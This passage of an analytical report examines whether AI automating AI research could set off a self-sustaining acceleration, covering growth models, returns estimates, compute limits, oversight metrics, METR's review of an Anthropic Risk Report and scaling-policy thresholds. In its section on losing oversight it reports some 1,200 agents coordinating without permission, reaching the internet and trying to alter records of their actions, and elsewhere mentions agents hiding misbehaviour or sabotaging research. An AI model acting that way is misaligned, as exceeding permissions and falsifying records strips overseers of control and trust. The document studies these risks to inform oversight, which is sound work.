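So crossing one half starts the acceleration only if r is 2. Suppose a laboratory has r = 1.5 and λ = 1, and people and AI each supply 100 units of labour. When software efficiency doubles, AI supplies 200 units and the total rises from 200 to 300, or 1.5 times. AI now supplies two thirds of the labour, but the problems have become 1.59 times as hard, so the pace of progress falls by about 5%.

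Progress would not slow down for long. AI's share of the labour is now 200 of 300, or 67%, which is the share needed at r = 1.5, and the next doubling of efficiency raises the pace by 5%. At r = 1.2, AI must do five times as much labour as people, which takes about 2.3 doublings from the halfway point. In this model, then, the loop starts only a few doublings after AI passes one half if r is comfortably above 1.

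The model assumes that AI and people are interchangeable, so enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of human labour. If some tasks still need people, AI's effective share may stay below 1/r however good the software becomes. The model also holds r constant and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

The loop depends on how much total research effort rises when AI's labour rises by 1%, so none of the published shares of code, hours or tasks can simply be substituted for s. If agents write 90% of a laboratory's code but doubling their work would add only 20% to its useful research, the laboratory's s is much closer to 20% than to 90%.

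### Estimates of r

Over a long period of steady progress, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. Both growth rates are uncertain, so r is uncertain too.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared statistical methods for estimating such returns and tried them on several kinds of software. They estimated that r was somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed evidence from several areas of AI software. They were more optimistic about the returns and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated the research.

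Cunningham and colleagues cite both works as evidence that software progress does not accelerate without additional feedback. This is compatible with Eth and Davidson's conclusion. Progress by a fixed team of people slows whenever β is above zero, but progress can accelerate at the same β once better software also supplies more researchers.

For their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1. They assume that research effort triples each year, because staff at leading laboratories had been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They also list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows. Some cover only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, while others cover the whole process. If effort triples each year, the estimates imply very different values of r:

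| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Share AI must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 | No share is enough |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, frontier models | 0.8 | No share is enough |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 | No share is enough |
| 3.5 times | The whole process | 1.1 | 88% |
| 10 times | The whole process | 2.1 | 48% |

Only the highest estimate puts the tipping point near one half. The estimate of research effort matters just as much. If effort only doubled each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of about 1.6 instead of 1. These figures all come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and nobody knows whether AI researchers would face the same returns.

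### Whether labour can replace compute

If an AI laboratory suddenly gained a million researchers, it would still have the same number of processors for experiments. How much this would limit progress depends on how easily research labour can replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how laboratories change their mix of the two when the relative price changes. If laboratories buy much more compute as it gets cheaper, and rely less on researchers, each can probably replace the other.

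Two versions of the model lead to opposite conclusions about whether labour can replace compute. In the first, which counts total research compute, each can easily replace the other. The second accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as the largest models grow, and in that version adding labour is nearly useless without more compute.

The formula Demirer and colleagues used to relate code to finished software shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose that labour and compute start out equally important, and a laboratory gets a thousand times as much labour but no more compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, research output rises about 270-fold. With an elasticity of 0.25, it rises by only 26%, because the shortage of compute limits what the additional AI researchers can do.

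Training compute could be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that much past algorithmic progress helps mainly large models. In an extreme version, better algorithms are useless until a laboratory has enough compute to run them, and progress on fixed compute eventually stops. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because laboratories kept buying more compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers or their AI agents would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs.

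Fixed compute is also a pessimistic assumption in one respect. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software loop, so progress can accelerate by itself even if neither loop is strong enough alone. In their terms, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 falls short of the required 1, but it would pass with an economic loop of 0.4. The economic loop is slower, because building data centres takes longer than changing code, but it can run while people do most of the research.

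### The strength of the feedback in 2026

To find out whether a self-sustaining acceleration had begun, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability from better software

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is above 1: the returns to research, the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the number of index points gained per unit of growth in software efficiency on a logarithmic scale. If the returns to research are 1 and the third quantity is about 6.5, as past data suggest, each additional point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity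 by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which is roughly what a 9% gain repeated 16 times produces. Because 9% is below the 15% needed for a self-sustaining acceleration, they conclude that one isn't under way, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

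Some corrections would lower the 9%. The economists think the reported uplift is very likely too high. Greenblatt's formula, which accounts for compute as well as labour, also reduces an uplift of 4 to a factor of about 2.1, or 5% per point.

Other changes favour an acceleration. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point was probably higher towards the end. If uplift had risen from 2 to 4 over the last four points, the recent gain would be about 19% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. So the conclusion that feedback is too weak depends on which estimate of past progress one accepts.

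In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

The condition can also be applied to spending. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in AI labour should raise research effort by AI's share of research spending, including spending on experiments, so that share takes the place of s. The economists' figures imply that doubling software efficiency makes the same spending on agents worth between about two and four times as much AI labour. With r at 1, meeting the condition would require agents to account for at least 51% of all research spending at the upper end of that range, and more than 100%, which is impossible, at the lower end. The tipping point is therefore close to one half only under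 the most favourable assumption, and no laboratory has published the share of its research spending that goes to agents.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't say what the share was. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%, and these would have very different implications.

Extra spending on agents may also bring diminishing returns, as the apple-picking model predicts. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents' results on the nanoGPT speedrun roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If this is typical, AI labour can grow very fast without adding much to research, unless the agents also become more capable.

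### The sceptical case and a reply

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against runaway growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that physical resources run out. He also points out that enormous increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance, as in chess. He thinks the singularity hypothesis needs strong evidence because it predicts extraordinary growth, and that its supporters haven't provided that evidence.

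The well-documented fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an acceleration. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled just over four times in that period, while density doubled about twenty times. This gives an r of nearly 5, far above 1, in an industry often cited as an example of diminishing returns. Chip research didn't start a self-reinforcing loop because denser chips could not do the research themselves.

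The argument from performance depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A chess rating or a benchmark score may rise by equal steps while the amount of research a model can do doubles with each step. Only the amount of research matters for the loop. Thorstad's argument about slow steps seems harder to answer, especially given Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results on compute.

*Rebooting the singularity* replies to criticisms of this kind. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one that requires less growth, and argues that the weaker version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also presents evidence that progress in machine learning could meet the conditions for the strong version.

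The growth model supports this distinction. Suppose a laboratory's software doubles in efficiency every year, and full automation suddenly multiplies its research labour by ten, with λ = 1 and r = 0.7. Progress starts at ten times the old pace and then slows, returning to the old pace after three years, when software has become about 215 times as efficient. At the old pace, that much progress would have taken almost eight years, and more than half of it comes in the first year. An institution that needed eight years to adapt would be in trouble, even though the loop never sustained itself.

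### The warning from Hinton, Bengio and others

On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers published a warning about this kind of acceleration, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. Clark and Pachocki work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the evidence well but also have an interest in how much importance people give it.

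Their argument is that because AI systems can be copied, automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the mere thousands of people who do frontier AI research. Those systems would help to build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. According to 董静's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report, the paper cites a study of three areas of AI research with central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI research were fully automated and returns stayed at similar levels, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, enough to fit a year of today's progress into about five weeks.

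The tipping point would come when AI supplied 83% of effective research labour if r is 1.2, or 53% if r is 1.9. Even on this paper's figures, then, an acceleration would begin only after AI's share passed one half.

The simple model gives a similar speed only near the top of the range. If software efficiency is tripling each year when automation becomes complete, and λ is 1, the pace takes about 1.7 years to rise tenfold at r = 1.9 but nearly five years at r = 1.2. The forecast in the paper may include an initial jump from the millions of new researchers. The model also shows how much room for improvement an explosion would need. Before the pace rises tenfold, software has to become about 130 times as efficient at r = 1.9 and a million times as efficient at r = 1.2. By comparison, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

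Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that the researchers call an intelligence explosion far from certain. According to 董静, they say productivity gains so far have not clearly passed the level that would trigger one. They discuss shortages of compute and data, diminishing returns, and the time experiments take. A frontier training run can last three months or more, and adding agents cannot cut that to five minutes. High-quality natural data may fall short of what training needs after 2028, and it isn't clear how far synthetic data can replace it.

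Earlier forecasts were also cautious. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the increase in agent use at the laboratories.

The warning doesn't depend on an explosion being likely. The researchers argue that governments need to prepare beforehand because there may be no time once one has begun. They want governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research and to be able to constrain an acceleration, such as by limiting how fast capabilities grow. They also want governments to prepare emergency plans for its effects. A speed limit would directly address the danger they describe, but a limit on AI's share of research would not, because progress can be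 fast or slow at the same share.

### A majority without a loop

AI can do most of AI research without causing an acceleration if its effective share is between one half and 1/r, or if r is 1 or less. The acceleration can also fail to occur because AI improves only part of the process.

Amdahl's law applies to compute as well as to working time. If training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them, they can at most halve the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve dominates. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already uses a processor at 50% efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

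A loop could also improve only a narrow set of abilities. Agents that are good at optimising code might build successors that are even better at it but not much better at tasks whose results are hard to check. AI software would then improve faster and faster, while medicine, law or the wider economy might change little. Narrow progress could still improve other abilities, for instance if agents found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

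### Danger before a majority

The opposite failure would be more serious. If r is above 2, progress starts to accelerate before AI does half of the research. At r = 2.5 and λ = 1, the tipping point is 40%. A laboratory where AI supplies 45% of the labour would speed up by about 10% over the next doubling of software efficiency. Few people would notice such a small change. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is far too wide to show a 10% change.

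*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a quantity modelled on the reproduction number of a disease. This quantity is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger and larger gains over successive generations of AI, and below 1 their effects die out. The closest equivalent in the simple model is r × s. A system can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and the transition needn't occur at any particular level of capability. Progress can also be very fast below 1, for instance if a laboratory buys many more chips.

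People can lose oversight of AI systems whatever share of AI research the systems do and however fast that research advances. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation coordinated without permission, reached the internet and tried to alter the records of their actions. The harm they could do did not depend on whether agents were doing 30% or 70% of OpenAI's research. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most are not known to have caused real harm.

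Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that people may have little or no oversight of automated research. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Which tasks they give up can matter more than how many. If agents did only a tenth of a laboratory's research, but that tenth included checking other agents' code and running the safety tests, the staff could miss a serious fault in the next model.

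## Who collects the figures and who can check them

Almost every figure for AI's share of the research at a leading laboratory comes from the laboratory itself. Google and Anthropic publish AI's share of their code, Anthropic also rates its work records by level of automation, and OpenAI counts the hours its agents run. Each company chose its own units and definitions, so nobody can tell from the figures which company has automated the most.

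AI models also do some of the measuring, as Claude does for Anthropic's automation index. Outsiders can't check Claude's ratings because they don't have the records.

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. That seems right, and the public therefore depends on what these companies choose to record and whom they allow to see it.

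### Fourteen metrics

The capital share of research spending is one of fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026. Some of the metrics measure the extent of automation, and others measure how it affects the pace of progress or oversight. Oversight here means that people understand the research and use that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Agents can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by helping to check the work.

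| Metric | Who could collect it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Companies, outside testers | Extent, progress |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Companies, outside researchers | Extent, progress, oversight |
| How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | Oversight |
| Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Companies, outside testers | Oversight |
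| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Companies, outside researchers | Extent, progress |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Companies, with outside survey designers | Extent, progress, oversight |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Companies, with outside survey designers | Extent, oversight |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with outside software | Extent, oversight |
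| Defects in AI's work, and when people found them | Companies | Oversight |
| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research | Companies | Oversight |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Companies, outsiders using public sources | Extent, progress, oversight |
| How compute divides among activities | Companies, outsiders using public sources | Extent |
| Capital share of research spending | Companies | Extent |
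| What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Extent, oversight |

Companies would have to collect most of this, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They think the best candidates for such reporting are AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute and the capital share.

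They recommend reading the metrics together because each can mislead. A laboratory might report few subversion incidents because its agents behave well or because they hide their misbehaviour. The number of researchers might rise even as automation advances, because people become more valuable while some of the work still depends on them.

Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues warn that a laboratory could automate nearly everything and speed up little because one human task still holds up the rest. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. By Amdahl's law, if people still do 5% of the work at their old pace, research can reach at most 20 times its old speed, but that limit disappears when AI takes over the last 5%.

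### Why the evidence may not settle the argument

CSET drew up its own list of indicators after a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some of the indicators are broad abilities that AI would probably need to automate research, such as completing tasks that take people months, coping with unclear goals and learning on the job.

CSET also arranges tests of research ability as a ladder. The lowest rung is software and hardware engineering, followed by conducting experiments, then having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026, CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Evidence about them might not appear until shortly before full automation, so CSET suggests watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

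The remaining indicators come from inside the companies and include hiring patterns, the size of the tasks people delegate, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one. CSET suggests estimating the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. It also proposes checking whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, people could remain central to research no matter how many of today's tasks AI takes over.

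CSET warns that even good data might not show in advance whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. For example, when models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could see a basic limit on their intelligence and the other a software problem that would soon be fixed. When AI automates more tasks, one side sees faster progress towards automating the rest, while the other sees AI finishing the easy tasks and progress about to stall. The workshop's participants still wanted more data, but CSET's warning means that nobody should expect a single indicator to show that an explosion is coming.

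### METR checks a Risk Report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a detailed outside check on such a claim.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people answered "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

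METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. "Unlikely" was the lowest answer, so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw almost none. Staff could read in the survey's title and introduction that it would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people could judge the limits of a model they had barely used.

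Another weakness was that Anthropic followed up only with the five. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the follow-up could move the result in only one direction, because nobody asked the other eleven to reconsider, though some of them might have misread the question and underestimated the model.

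Anthropic counted one of the five as saying that the model fell short, though this person never said so directly. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the summary of its original review, but dropped the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR had access to information that the public did not. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, including passages Anthropic had removed from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

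METR agreed that the risk was very low but said that Anthropic's report didn't establish this, and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It was persuaded largely by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without any credible sign that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. Such evidence exists only for released models. If a laboratory kept its best model for internal use, a reviewer would depend much more on what the company chose to share.

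METR also questioned whether ruling out full automation was enough. AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only set the direction, and progress could still speed up enormously. By most measures of effort, AI would then be far past the contribution threshold, even though Anthropic could truthfully say it hadn't fully automated the research.

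The review began on 6 March and came out in May. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

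### Thresholds with consequences

Several laboratories have promised to take extra precautions once AI automates research to a stated degree. None of the thresholds described here is a share of the work, so AI could do more than half of it without crossing any of them.

In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which Chan and colleagues quote, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

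Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold that the company can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

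METR's November estimates left open whether AI has to account for all of a doubling or only most of it. The policy's wording helps with this question because it requires only a substantial part. Anthropic may also count a doubling that it only expects.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In an earlier version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, the company said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card statement is about a single model, while the later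 one is about where the research is heading.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats and misbehaviour;
- assess its models systematically for unwanted goals and behaviour;
- find ways around its own safeguards better than the outside hackers it pays to look for them;
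- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic had already completed part of this. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met its goal for testing its safeguards on 6 October, using an automated system and focusing on biological weapons.

Sources disagree about how firmly the plans bind Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a commitment to pursue the relevant goals whatever competitors do. Anthropic calls the goals public targets rather than hard commitments. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the policy is a real commitment because the company can change it at any time.

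Anthropic has changed the threshold before. From March 2025, it used a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current threshold doesn't use the entry-level test.

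In April, Anthropic clarified that "doubling" meant the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. It said this didn't significantly change the policy, but the difference is large. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. There were good reasons for the change, since the danger depends more directly on the pace of progress than on researchers' productivity, but a company that sets its own threshold can also choose one that is harder to reach.

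### Reasons to understate and to exaggerate

Once crossing a threshold has consequences, a company has a reason to report a figure below it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. To protect their reputations, researchers might also play down AI's part in important decisions.

A company can do this without lying, because estimates of the speed-up are so uncertain that a reasonable choice of baseline or benchmark can put the result above or below a doubling.

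But companies can also gain from reporting high figures. CSET notes that they may share information selectively to attract investors, and high figures also help them recruit staff and sell coding tools. A claim that AI writes most of a company's code is good publicity and triggers no extra precautions. The same company could therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much of its code AI writes and to understate how much AI speeds up its research.

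Anthropic's announcement in November doesn't fit either pattern neatly. Meeting the threshold brought new obligations and criticism. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying the Financial Times and a public statement, reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. A claim that creates problems for a company is usually more credible than one that only makes it look good. But investors may also take rapid automation as a sign that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, and companies that leave serious risks out of a prospectus can face lawsuits. The timing alone doesn't show which of these reasons mattered most.

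### Comparable figures and outside access

The measurements Anthropic proposed in September would make laboratories easier to compare, but only if every laboratory measured in the same way. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of the data by a standard method, starting with staff surveys. This would have avoided several of the faults METR found. METR recommends wording questions neutrally, surveying more people, and letting them answer with any percentage.

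Governments could make reporting compulsory. California already requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. CSET says this law and the European Union's code of practice do little to reveal how far companies have automated research. CSET suggests detailed private reports to governments and more general public ones.

CSET also sees a risk in strict rules. Some participants with government experience said companies were willing to share information informally. A legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what gets shared, and could write into law definitions that soon go out of date. Protecting whistleblowers would also help, since most existing protection covers reports of illegal conduct, and automating research very quickly with little oversight may be legal.

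Evaluators could also work inside the laboratories. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's agents. An evaluator with such access could look for missing evidence instead of relying on documents the company selects. To check figures on automation, the evaluator would also need access to work records and compute logs.

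Access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's later assessment show. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust hadn't requested a review of the August report and says it should at least do so next time.
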